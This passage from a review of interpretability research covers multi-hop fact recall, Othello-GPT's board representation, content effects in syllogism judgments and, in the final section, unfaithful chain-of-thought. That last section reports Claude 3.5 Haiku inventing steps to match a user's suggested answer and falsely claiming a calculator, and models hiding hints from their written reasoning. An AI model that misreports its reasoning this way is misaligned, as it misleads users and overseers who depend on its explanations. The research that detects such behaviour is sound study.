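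In the successful cases, the model used the bridge, which had formed by layer 5. Replacing it there with random noise damaged the answer, but replacing it with a representation of the same symbol from a different fact could still produce the right answer. To rule out that the next position already held the answer, the researchers took that position's activity from a question with a different answer. As training went on, these replacements worked more often, and accuracy on new questions rose too.

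When the model fails, the lower layers seem to find the intermediate answer just as well as when it succeeds, but the upper layers can't take the next step from it. Zhang and colleagues explain this by how the model learns single facts. When it answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output, so the upper layers never have to learn that fact as a step from one symbol to another.

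If that is right, running the bridge through the lower layers again should help, as it did in *Hopping Too Late*. The team built a version of the model that passes its activity through the same layers twice. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was one of the 5%, and to 84% when both were. On sentences about real facts, the looped model's accuracy was 79% and 66%.

### A bridge in a form the second step can't read

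A model can also learn a new fact in a form that it can state but not reason from. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) studied this in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to say that an invented person, Lena Hart, is now a citizen of Japan. The model says Japan when asked for her country, but when asked who is the head of state of her country, it may still name the head of state of her old one. The fine-tuned models recalled 97 to 100% of the new facts but correctly answered only 30% of 213 two-step questions that depended on them. Before fine-tuning, they had correctly answered 51 to 54% of the corresponding questions about the original facts.

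To find where the second step reads the bridge, Shi inserted the correct entity at different layers of the unmodified models, which helped in the early and middle layers but not in the late ones. Fine-tuning had hardly changed the representation of the bridge at the layers that matter. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, where the second step finishes reading, this representation was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning. But the new entity was clearly somewhere in the models, because in 25 to 56% of their errors they gave the bridge itself as the answer, such as Japan when the question asked for a head of state.

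Shi then repaired the bridge without further training. He copied the original model's representation of "Japan" from the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and pasted it into one layer at the bridge. This raised accuracy on Qwen2.5 from 21–28%, depending on how the model had learned the fact, to 54–55%. Accuracy reached 35–45% on Llama 3 and 45–51% on Qwen3. Pasting in the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

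The reverse experiment worked as well. Shi trained other copies of the models with an added penalty that pulls the bridge towards the form the second step can read:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

Here h is the model's activity at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's activity when it reads "Japan". In these copies, putting the old country back at the bridge cut accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. Since accuracy rises with the right country at the bridge and falls with the wrong one, the second step must be using the activity there.

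With the penalty, the models answered 62 to 71% of the 213 questions, more than with their original knowledge. The method also raised Llama 3's accuracy on the invented people from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the bridge. Pulling the bridge instead towards the vector that makes a model *output* the word "Japan" gave only 22 or 23% on the 213 questions. So a representation that makes the model say a word does not necessarily let it take the next step.

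A researcher who looks for the bridge with the *logit lens* could easily report that it is absent when the model is using it. The logit lens takes activity from a middle layer and converts it into words as if it came from the last layer. For facts that Qwen2.5-7B had learned before any fine-tuning, the lens's top ten words included the right one 78% of the time at the point where the model output the fact. At the bridge of a two-step question, they included the right one at most 0.1% of the time across layers 8 to 26. But Qwen was answering about half of such questions correctly, and the swaps show that the second step uses something there.

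### Direct links between facts never seen together

SOCRATES excludes subject-answer pairs that appear together in its substitute collection. A model might still directly link two things it has never seen together. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) showed this in small models.

Researchers trained models only on single facts, from a to b and from b to c, and then asked for c given a. The models failed until the researchers added the apparently trivial task of repeating b when given b. This worked even in a model with a single layer, which scores every possible output by adding up a contribution from each input symbol and has no stage at which b could lead to c.

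The model succeeds because learning to repeat the bridge b makes b, as an input, give high scores to both b and the answer c, and training passes some of that pattern on to the starting entity a. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a adds 2 points to b and 1 to c. The first relation adds 3 points to every possible bridge, and the second adds 5 to every possible answer. Given a and the first relation, b wins with 5 points. Given a and both relations, c wins with 6 points, while b and the other answers get 5. The answer is correct and b also scores high, but this is a bypass because the model didn't use b to produce c. It can happen even when no training example contains a and c together.

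Larger models have more layers and needn't answer by word association. Lin and colleagues looked for signs that they do by fine-tuning pretrained language models on single facts and then leaving the first relation out of the question, as in "the novel was born in the city of". Even without any mention of the author, the right city became much more likely on questions the models had newly learned to answer, but only slightly more likely on questions they still got wrong. A direct link from novel to city would produce this result. But the models might also be supplying the missing step, as a person reading such an odd sentence probably would.

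Replacing the model's internal representation of the author with that of a different author would help to distinguish two-step reasoning from word association. The same experiment on the SOCRATES questions whose intermediate answer is a country would show how much of the 80% depends on the model's representation of that country.

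## Othello-GPT: a represented board and moves chosen by simpler rules

The game of Othello has become a standard test of whether a model represents the facts behind its answers and uses them. The middle step is the whole board position, and a short program can compute the correct position after every move. This makes it easier to check than a two-step question about the Olympics, where researchers have to search a large network for a single year.

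Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board with black and white discs, starting with four discs in the centre. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs. The opponent's discs in that line then change colour. A player who can't do this misses a turn. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have changed several times.

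In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. It has eight layers, about 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, and its training didn't reward winning. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data with no games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

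### Mine, yours and empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A probe with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at its best, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained model, so they concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

Earlier linear probes had performed poorly mostly because of how the discs were labelled. With discs labelled black or white, their accuracy never exceeded about 75%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy.

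The labels matter so much because a linear probe can't combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is to get the disc's colour. Let s be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let p be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when s × p = 1, which means s and p are equal. If the model represents s and p separately, a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two, and no such sum can pick out the cases where they are equal, for the same reason that a single feature in Haiku can't compute the sum of two separate digits. A nonlinear probe can multiply s by p, which is probably how the earlier one recovered the colours.

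Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for this encoding works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that the directions for individual squares share a common structure. They could rebuild the linear probes from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines them.

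### Flipping a disc inside the model

To find out whether the model uses this board, Nanda and colleagues changed it. If x is the model's activity at some layer and w is the probe's direction for "this square is mine", they replaced x with

x + αw,

where α sets the strength of the push. They did this at every layer, which should turn a disc from "yours" to "mine" without changing the list of moves. If N moves were legal on the altered board, they compared those with the model's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed.

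Across 1,000 positions, the unmodified model averaged 2.7 such errors because it was still predicting moves for the real board. With the push, the average fell to 0.10. Erasing a disc by pushing towards "empty" gave an average of 0.02. Li and colleagues had earlier got similar results by adjusting the model's activity step by step until their nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board. Their method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model can't simply have been recalling a familiar position.

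This is the same kind of evidence as replacing Texas with California, because the experimenters predicted particular new answers and got them. This evidence has held up better than the claim that the board code is nonlinear. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained models on mixtures of Othello and variants with different rules, including one that removes surrounded discs instead of flipping them. Probes trained on one game could change the represented board in another nearly as effectively as that game's own probes.

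*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) casts more doubt on board probes in game-playing models. In its tests, the change in activity that would most affect the probe's reading was almost at right angles to the one that would most affect the next move. The probe also sometimes matched the true board better than the model's own prediction did. But the probe and the output stage read the same final vector, so the model could have used the board in earlier layers and left a copy of it behind, as BERT may have done with phrase boundaries. The interventions in Othello-GPT changed those earlier layers too, so they are better evidence of whether the model uses the board.

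### Moves before boards

Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the correct board. This should not happen if the model always worked out the board and then chose a move. They compared the first layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the logit lens gave all the legal moves. From about move 30, the moves sometimes came first, and did so more often as the game went on.

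Because a model may not need all 64 squares, the researchers repeated the test requiring only 90% of the board, and then only the squares that make the legal moves legal. The moves still sometimes came first. If anything, the comparison favors the board, because the researchers trained a separate board probe for each layer, while the logit lens used to detect the moves can miss what earlier layers represent.

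Near the end of a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may then use a simpler rule, perhaps combining "empty" with "surrounded by my discs". This rule would bypass only some of the colours and would still depend on which squares are empty. A square outside the centre is empty exactly when its token hasn't appeared in the list of moves, and a probe could read this with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step.

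The colours still affect late-game predictions. When the researchers flipped discs in the model's represented board after move 30, the model made 0.11 errors measured against the altered board, compared with 1.99 without the intervention. So the model doesn't strictly bypass the board, though the simpler rule could be a parallel route that would often have been enough alone. The researchers also raise the possibility that early layers make a rough guess and later ones correct it using the board. Removing the colours while leaving "empty" intact would help to show how well the simpler rule predicts legal moves without them.

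*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) plots the probability of an illegal move, which reaches 7.1% by move 58. According to the paper's appendix, this probability is cumulative, so it would tend to rise even if every move carried the same small risk. Spread evenly over the game, 7.1% is only about 0.1% per move. The curve therefore doesn't by itself show that the model gets worse as it comes to rely on simpler rules. The board probes do become less accurate late in the game, but Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model tracks the board poorly because it has another method, or needs another method because it can't keep track of the board.

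### A rule about four squares

A person following a game updates the board after each move. A transformer can't easily do this, because it computes the board only by its middle layers, and the early layers can't use that result when processing the next move. Othello-GPT's eight layers are also too few to make 60 updates one after another. The model has to reconstruct the position from the list of moves in a few steps.

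Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that it works out the state of the board with many local rules, much like the rules of thumb that other models use in arithmetic. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule. A neuron in the second layer responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the represented state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The squares from A4 to D4 run in a line from the edge of the board to the centre.

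Suppose White has just played A4 and Black is about to move, so that white discs are "yours":

| | B4 | C4 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, before the move | black | black | white |
| Position 1, after the move | white | white | white |
| Position 2, before the move | white | black | white |
| Position 2, after the move | white | black | white |
| Output of the rule in both positions | yours | yours | yours |

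In position 1, White's new disc and D4 enclose the two black discs, which turn white, so the rule is right about all three squares. In position 2, B4 is already white, so nothing in this line changes. (White's move could still be legal, for example if it captures a black disc at A5 because A6 is white.) C4 stays black, but the rule pushes it towards "yours". When this neuron makes this kind of mistake, later layers usually correct it, but the model takes longer to settle on the state of these squares.

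The rule is crude and applies only to this part of the board. But its output is part of the represented board, and it pushes activations along the directions the probe reads. Many unreliable rules can together produce a reliable representation of the board. Using such rules to work out the position is quite different from choosing a move without using the position.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* questions whether single neurons do most of this computation, and proposes that attention copies the colours of squares from earlier moves. It also reports that a particular set of single-neuron rules for flipping discs didn't fit when tested, but treats this as only mild evidence against the general idea.

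### Pattern detectors and clock neurons

Other rules take the board as their input. A neuron might respond when one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", and then raise the empty square's score. Those three facts are enough to make the move legal, so the rule is sound even though it doesn't use the other 61 squares.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting short decision trees that predict each neuron's activity from the state of the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The model remained accurate when the trees' outputs replaced such rule-like neurons in several layers at once, but its accuracy fell sharply when the neurons were removed.

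The researchers also switched off only the neurons for one pattern that made a square legal. They compared positions where that pattern was present with positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The square's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points in positions with the pattern and 3.1 in the comparison positions. For squares away from the centre, switching off the neurons cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the pattern, ten times as often as in the comparison positions. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but the move usually kept some of its probability, and Singh and colleagues think there are other mechanisms they have not found.

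The 2024 project also found *clock neurons*, which are the best candidates for a real shortcut. They respond to how many moves have been played, largely regardless of which moves those were. Corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game and more often legal later, so a neuron that raises their scores after move 40 would improve the predictions without any information about the position. The researchers suspected that clock neurons do this, but didn't establish how the model uses them.

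If this is right, these neurons provide a baseline prediction that the pattern detectors then confirm or override. This parallel route is probably weak, since move number alone can't distinguish two boards at the same stage.

### Similar models and different tasks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including much larger ones such as Mistral and Llama 2. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to 3 to 6% when the models predicted two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a mapping that aligned one model's internal vectors with another's, and often found a close match. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

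This conclusion is hard to accept because the study didn't change the represented board to see whether the moves changed, and two models that had learned the same shortcuts might match just as well. The study also compared models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, GPT-2 and Bart matched at 91 to 93%, even though their top predictions were illegal 27% and 32% of the time. So a close match doesn't require an accurate board. The study more convincingly shows that many kinds of model can learn to predict legal moves.

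Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models trained on Othello moves use the board when learning something new. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the models on a few examples, and compared their predictions for different lists of moves that led to the same board. The transformer's predictions agreed about 70% of the time, no better than those of a transformer that had never seen Othello. Models also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves, which they describe as recovering "enough of" the board.

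These results limit the sense in which we can say the model has learned the board, but they don't show that it ignores the board when it predicts moves. Many of the local rules either produce the represented board or read from it, although Vafa and colleagues cite these rules as support for the view that models rely on heuristics rather than the board.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) help explain why Othello-GPT represents some squares better than others. They separated squares that affect the next legal moves from squares that don't. Probes read the irrelevant squares less accurately, but still better than chance. The researchers tracked the training updates and found that training to predict the immediate next move had no measurable effect on learning these squares. The model learned them partly because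 they help at later moves and partly because it uses the same weights at every point in the game. Othello-GPT therefore represents discs that play no part in its current prediction, but it isn't bypassing relevant reasoning when it ignores them, because they provide no evidence about that move.

Models trained on human championship games are more suspect. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Vafa's group in which such a model accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games didn't have this trouble. Experts play a narrow range of openings, so the championship model may have learned which moves tend to follow which. But its representation of the board is also worse. Even the nonlinear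 probes of Li and colleagues got at least 9% of its squares wrong. Some of its failures may therefore come from representing the board incorrectly rather than from ignoring a correct representation.

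## Judging arguments by form or by plausibility

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever the argument is about. The standard examples are *syllogisms*, which have two premises, a conclusion and three terms. For example, all dogs are mammals, and all mammals are animals, so all dogs are animals. "Mammals" is the *middle term*, which appears in both premises and links the other two terms. The argument would be valid with any other three terms, even if they made the premises false, because whenever all A are B and all B are C, all A are C.

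People find it hard to ignore an argument's subject matter when judging whether it is valid. In experiments going back to the 1980s, they often accepted invalid arguments because the conclusions were believable. Subject matter also affects language models' judgments, and researchers call this the *content effect*. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with two valid arguments. One says that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits. The other says that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. A model is less likely to accept the second. Form could explain part of the difference, because the first conclusion is about all apples and the second is about some (which also assumes that there are apples).

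### Four kinds of argument

A better comparison varies form and plausibility separately. Here "plausible" means that the conclusion is true in the real world:

| Kind | Argument | Verdict from form | Verdict from plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All dogs are mammals. All mammals are animals. So all dogs are animals. | valid | valid |
| Valid, implausible | All dogs are mammals. All mammals are birds. So all dogs are birds. | valid | invalid |
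| Invalid, plausible | All dogs are animals. All mammals are animals. So all dogs are mammals. | invalid | valid |
| Invalid, implausible | All dogs are animals. All birds are animals. So all dogs are birds. | invalid | invalid |

Judging an argument by its form gives the right answer in all four rows. Judging it by plausibility gives the right answer only in the first and last, so a model that answers those correctly could have used either method or both. Only the two middle rows, where the methods give different answers, can show which one the model used. Researchers need both rows, because a model that calls every argument valid will get the second one right without considering the argument's form.

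Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models on 1,280 syllogisms about nested categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Answering at once, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion, but only 61% of those with an implausible one. It rejected 98% of the invalid arguments with implausible conclusions and 68% of those with plausible ones. The researchers define the content effect as the average of the two gaps:

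CE = ½ [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 35 points.

Qwen3-14B had a content effect of 21 points. When the models reasoned step by step in text before answering, the effect fell to about 10 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 1 for Qwen3-14B.

Measures that don't balance the four kinds of argument can mislead. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) compared 14 models' accuracy on 82 arguments where form and believability agreed and 78 where they didn't. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, with 82% of the first group right and 35% of the second. But the researchers counted arguments made of nonsense words as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the first group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the second. A model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% and 26%. Llama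 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so its gap is probably due more to a general tendency to reject arguments than to their content.

The best models did well on both groups, which no such habit could explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 98.6%. The strongest models now show almost no content effect on short syllogisms, and most research on its causes has studied smaller models.

### How GPT-2 Medium completes a syllogism

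Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that handle form. They studied GPT-2 Medium, an early model with 384 attention heads, and replaced the terms in each argument with letters so that world knowledge couldn't help. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the model should continue with C. The main competing answer is B, because it followed the words "all A are" earlier in the prompt. The researchers measured success by how much C's score exceeded B's.

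To find the heads that link the two premises, they changed the second B to a new letter, giving "All A are B. All D are C." C no longer follows, and B becomes the better completion. They then copied in activity from the original run, one head at a time, to see which heads restored the preference for C. Head 10 in layer 11 stood out. At the position of C in the second premise, it attends mostly to the preceding B. It relies on four earlier heads that match the second B with the first.

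The head suppresses B. Kim and colleagues used the logit lens to check its effect for all 26 letters, and it lowered the score of whichever letter it attended to. To find how this information reaches the end of the prompt, they replaced all the letters at once and again patched heads individually. Three later heads copy C to the final position, and another attends to A and B and pushes the output away from B. Five heads push the output towards B, including some early ones that repeat the first premise. So the model first leans towards "all A are B", then detects that B occurs in both premises, suppresses it, and ends up with C.

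The researchers tested this circuit by setting heads to their average activity. The model's preference for C fell when they did this to the circuit's heads but stayed fully intact when they did it to all the other heads, so on these prompts the circuit was both necessary and sufficient. The results also held with numbers instead of letters, or "each A is B" instead of "all A are B".

The circuit is sensitive to form, but it doesn't check validity. "All A are B" and "all C are B" also share a term, but it doesn't follow that all A are C. A model that suppressed B here and answered C would be wrong. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on 15 valid forms of syllogism. It met their criteria on the four that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly at least 60% of the time. On "All A are B. All B are C", the model was right only 67% of the time. For some forms with negative premises, its accuracy was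 below 10%.

### When the premises are false

Kim and colleagues then tested the circuit on arguments that used ordinary words. Some had true premises (all men are humans, all humans are mortal) and others had a false one (all pilots are people, all people are blond). Removing the circuit reduced performance on both kinds, so the model also uses it for arguments in ordinary words. Keeping only the circuit restored much of the performance on arguments with true premises, but not on those with a false premise.

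A second test changed the subject of the argument. Whether the subject is men or pilots shouldn't affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". In arguments written with letters, changing the subject changed the right answer's lead by an average of 0.00 points. In those written with words, it lowered the lead by an average of 0.66 points, about three times the original lead, so the middle term ended up ahead on average. The effect varied widely between arguments, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

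Kim and colleagues conclude that other heads, which encode world knowledge, contaminate the circuit. Beckmann and Queloz go further, saying that content-based mechanisms drown out the circuit. The subject test shows that something besides form affects the answer. But if the other heads only interfered, silencing them should have *helped* with false premises. Instead, the circuit alone did worse than the whole model. At least some of those heads must therefore support the right answer, perhaps just by processing the words. Researchers would need to test heads individually to find out which ones oppose it.

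False premises do not always make the task harder. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-410M each have a similar circuit, but false premises affected them differently. Llama-3.2-1B completed 81% of arguments correctly with true premises and 70% with false ones, while Pythia-410M completed 40% correctly with true premises and 51% with false ones.

Work from 2026 fits the general picture but doesn't settle the dispute. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, found heads in newer models such as Llama-3.1-8B that select premises and rules while the model writes out a deduction. Removing these heads, about 3% of the total, severely damaged performance on two tests of deduction and only slightly reduced scores on a test of general knowledge. But the researchers used letters to find these heads, so the results don't show what happens when content and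 form conflict. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the heads doing a job can change with training and model size while the overall method stays the same. If so, there is little reason to expect head 10 in layer 11 to do the same job in other models. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites the contaminated circuit as a reason to have a separate program verify arguments, but a direct retest of the circuit is hard to find.

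### Steering the verdict

Researchers have mostly studied how models judge arguments, as opposed to completing them, through whole directions in the model's activity. Bertolazzi and colleagues took a model's average activity just before it answered "valid" and subtracted its average activity just before it answered "invalid". They did the same for judgments of whether a single statement was true or false. In the later layers, where adding or subtracting these vectors could flip most answers, the two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Vectors computed the same way for two other yes-or-no tasks had little in common with the validity vector.

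The plausibility vector could also flip the model's verdicts on validity. A push towards "true" can therefore act as a push towards "valid", which is how plausibility might affect its verdicts. This may be partly because "true" and "valid" are close in meaning and the vectors come from just before the model answers. The overlap between the vectors can't fully explain the content effect, since step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the effect without significantly reducing the overlap.

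In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the content effect from eight small models. They built about 16,000 syllogisms of the four kinds and recorded each model's activity on some of them. To get a steering vector, they subtracted the average activity on arguments the model misjudged from the average on those it judged correctly. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activity in a later layer, much as researchers had edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board. For Llama 3.2 1B, the best multiple raised accuracy from 58% to 74% and cut their measure of the content effect from 44 to 6. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy rose only one point, to 90%, but the content effect fell from 5.4 to 1.0.

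It is less clear that the models had begun to judge by form. For both of these models the best α was negative, so steering pushed their activity away from the pattern that went with correct answers. Valentino and colleagues' measure of the content effect also includes the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A model that called everything valid would score at least 50 on it, even though it ignored content. Llama 3.2 1B was not much more accurate than chance before steering, so steering may mainly have corrected a preference for one verdict. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar measure in a competition on syllogisms, so the same caution applies to scores from that competition.

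Pushing Llama 3.2 3B's internal activity in the same direction for every argument did not help. One direction improved its accuracy on valid arguments, and the other improved it on invalid ones. Valentino and colleagues therefore chose the direction for each argument by finding the training examples with the most similar internal activity and checking whether most of them were valid. Accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, and the content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0.

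This result is better evidence about what the model represents than about how it reasons. The activity must contain considerable information about validity that the model's verdicts don't reflect. But the likely verdict came from the comparison with labelled examples, and the push then moved the model towards it. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a target closer to form itself. Its method learns to predict the activity that the same argument would produce if letters replaced its terms, and uses that prediction as the target.

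A model's content effect can shrink without its logic improving. Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced the effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 35 points to 7 by adding the difference between the model's average activity on the validity task and on the true-or-false task, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on plausibility.

### The plausible arguments a model gets right

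Suppose a model accepts a valid argument that all dogs are animals but rejects an equally valid one that all dogs are birds. Form may still have contributed to the first verdict. In an invented example, a valid form adds 2 points toward answering "valid" and an invalid form subtracts 2, while a plausible conclusion adds 3 and an implausible one subtracts 3. The model answers "valid" if the total is above zero.

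The argument about animals gets 5 points and the valid argument about birds gets −1. If letters replaced the terms in the argument about animals, it would get 2 points and the model would still accept it. Form therefore contributed to the first verdict. Either form or plausibility would have been enough alone, so the verdict was overdetermined. Form still helped cause the answer when the content was ordinary, even though odd content would have outweighed it.

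More troublingly, the model also accepts the invalid argument for the conclusion that all dogs are mammals, which gets −2 + 3 = 1 point. It accepts any argument with a plausible conclusion, whatever the form. A good reason contributed to its correct verdict on the first argument, but the model would have given the same verdict if that reason had been missing or if the form had counted against validity.

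Real models fall somewhere in between. Qwen2.5-32B accepted all the plausible valid arguments and about a third of the plausible invalid ones. If the two sets are otherwise comparable, it would have given about a third of its correct "valid" verdicts on plausible arguments even if the form had been invalid. An invalid form would have changed the other two-thirds, though plausibility may have contributed to those too.

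These percentages don't show which verdicts belong to which group. Identifying them would take the same kind of experiment as for the Dallas prompt, with the plausibility direction and the components that track form as the two routes to remove. The circuit in GPT-2 Medium is not enough, because it completes conclusions and nobody has shown that it also produces verdicts.

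## Correct answers that depend on a hint or an irrelevant detail

A plausible conclusion can push a model towards the right verdict on an argument, and a user's suggested answer can have a much stronger effect. The model may then solve the problem, copy the suggestion, or do some of each, and if the suggestion is correct, the answer is the same in every case. Many models write out their steps before answering, but the steps may not show which of these happened, because a model can fit them to the suggestion.

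### Working backwards from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine, at least not directly, but in its written steps it gave the value as 0.8, which multiplied by 5 gives 4.

The attribution graph suggests that the model worked backward from the user's answer of 4 to get 0.8 for the cosine. Features for the 4 and for the 5 activate features for dividing 4 by 5, and these make the model more likely to write an 8 after the decimal point. In its written steps, however, the model derives the answer from the cosine.

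In radians, the cosine of 23,423 is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. Five times the cosine is about 3.78, so 4 is correct to the nearest whole number, but not if the result has to be rounded down. Someone who checked these steps with a calculator might accept them, even though Haiku seems to have done no trigonometry to get them.

When the team suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, Haiku's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the number that the user suggested, Haiku consistently wrote steps that ended at the new number. The second test is more convincing and requires no access to the model's internals.

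Haiku's written steps matched its computation when it had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that it computed the square root of 64, which is 8, and used that. It reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, despite some second-guessing. In a version of the cosine problem without a suggested answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph for that problem shows no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing, though the method could have missed something.

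Haiku told its story about carrying a 1 after it had already answered 95, whereas the 0.8 came before the answer and may well have helped to produce it. Once "0.8" is in the text, the model can multiply it by 5. Deleting the step might therefore change the answer, which would show that the model uses it. But the step can't be evidence that the answer is 4, because the model derived the 0.8 from the 4.

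This isn't a bypass either, since nothing suggests that Haiku represented the true cosine and then didn't use it. The graph also can't explain why Haiku relied on the suggestion, because that depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and they had a good idea of what they would find.

### Hints that lead to the right answer

Models often leave hints out of their written reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes tests from April 2025 in which Anthropic gave two models hints about how to answer questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The written steps may still have affected the answer in the other cases. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, whose work Exame also describes, found that a hint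 can influence the answer through the written steps without appearing in them, as the user's 4 did in Haiku's steps.

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected solutions that all end in the correct answer. They gave maths problems to two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. If a model solved a problem, they kept its solution as genuine. If it failed, they asked again and added the hint "I think the answer is [correct answer] but I'm not sure". They kept the new solution if the model switched to the correct answer and never referred to the hint. This gave 185 hinted and 428 genuine solutions from Llama, and 70 and 464 from Qwen.

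In one case, Llama chose option E without a hint. When given a hint towards B, the correct option, it wrote a coherent derivation of B. The derivation shows no sign of the hint, and readers would have to compare the two runs to see that the answer changed.

The researchers then tested how well various measures could separate the hinted solutions from the genuine ones. They report each measure's AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a random hinted solution as more suspicious than a random genuine one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

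| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activity after the whole solution | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Probe on the model's activity after the question only | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Classifier trained on the text | 0.611 | 0.751 |
| Surface features of the text | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| Effect of removing steps | 0.389 | 0.251 |

The probes did best, but part of their success probably comes from differences in problem difficulty. The model was given hints only on problems it had just got wrong, so the hinted problems are probably harder, and a probe can detect some of that difficulty from the question alone. The probe on the whole solution still beat the best simpler measure by about 0.1 in each model.

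What the probe detects is also unclear. The researchers fed each finished solution back into the model without the hint and recorded the model's activity at the end. The probe therefore can't be detecting the hint itself, but it measures what the model represents when processing the finished solution, which may differ from what the model represented while writing it.

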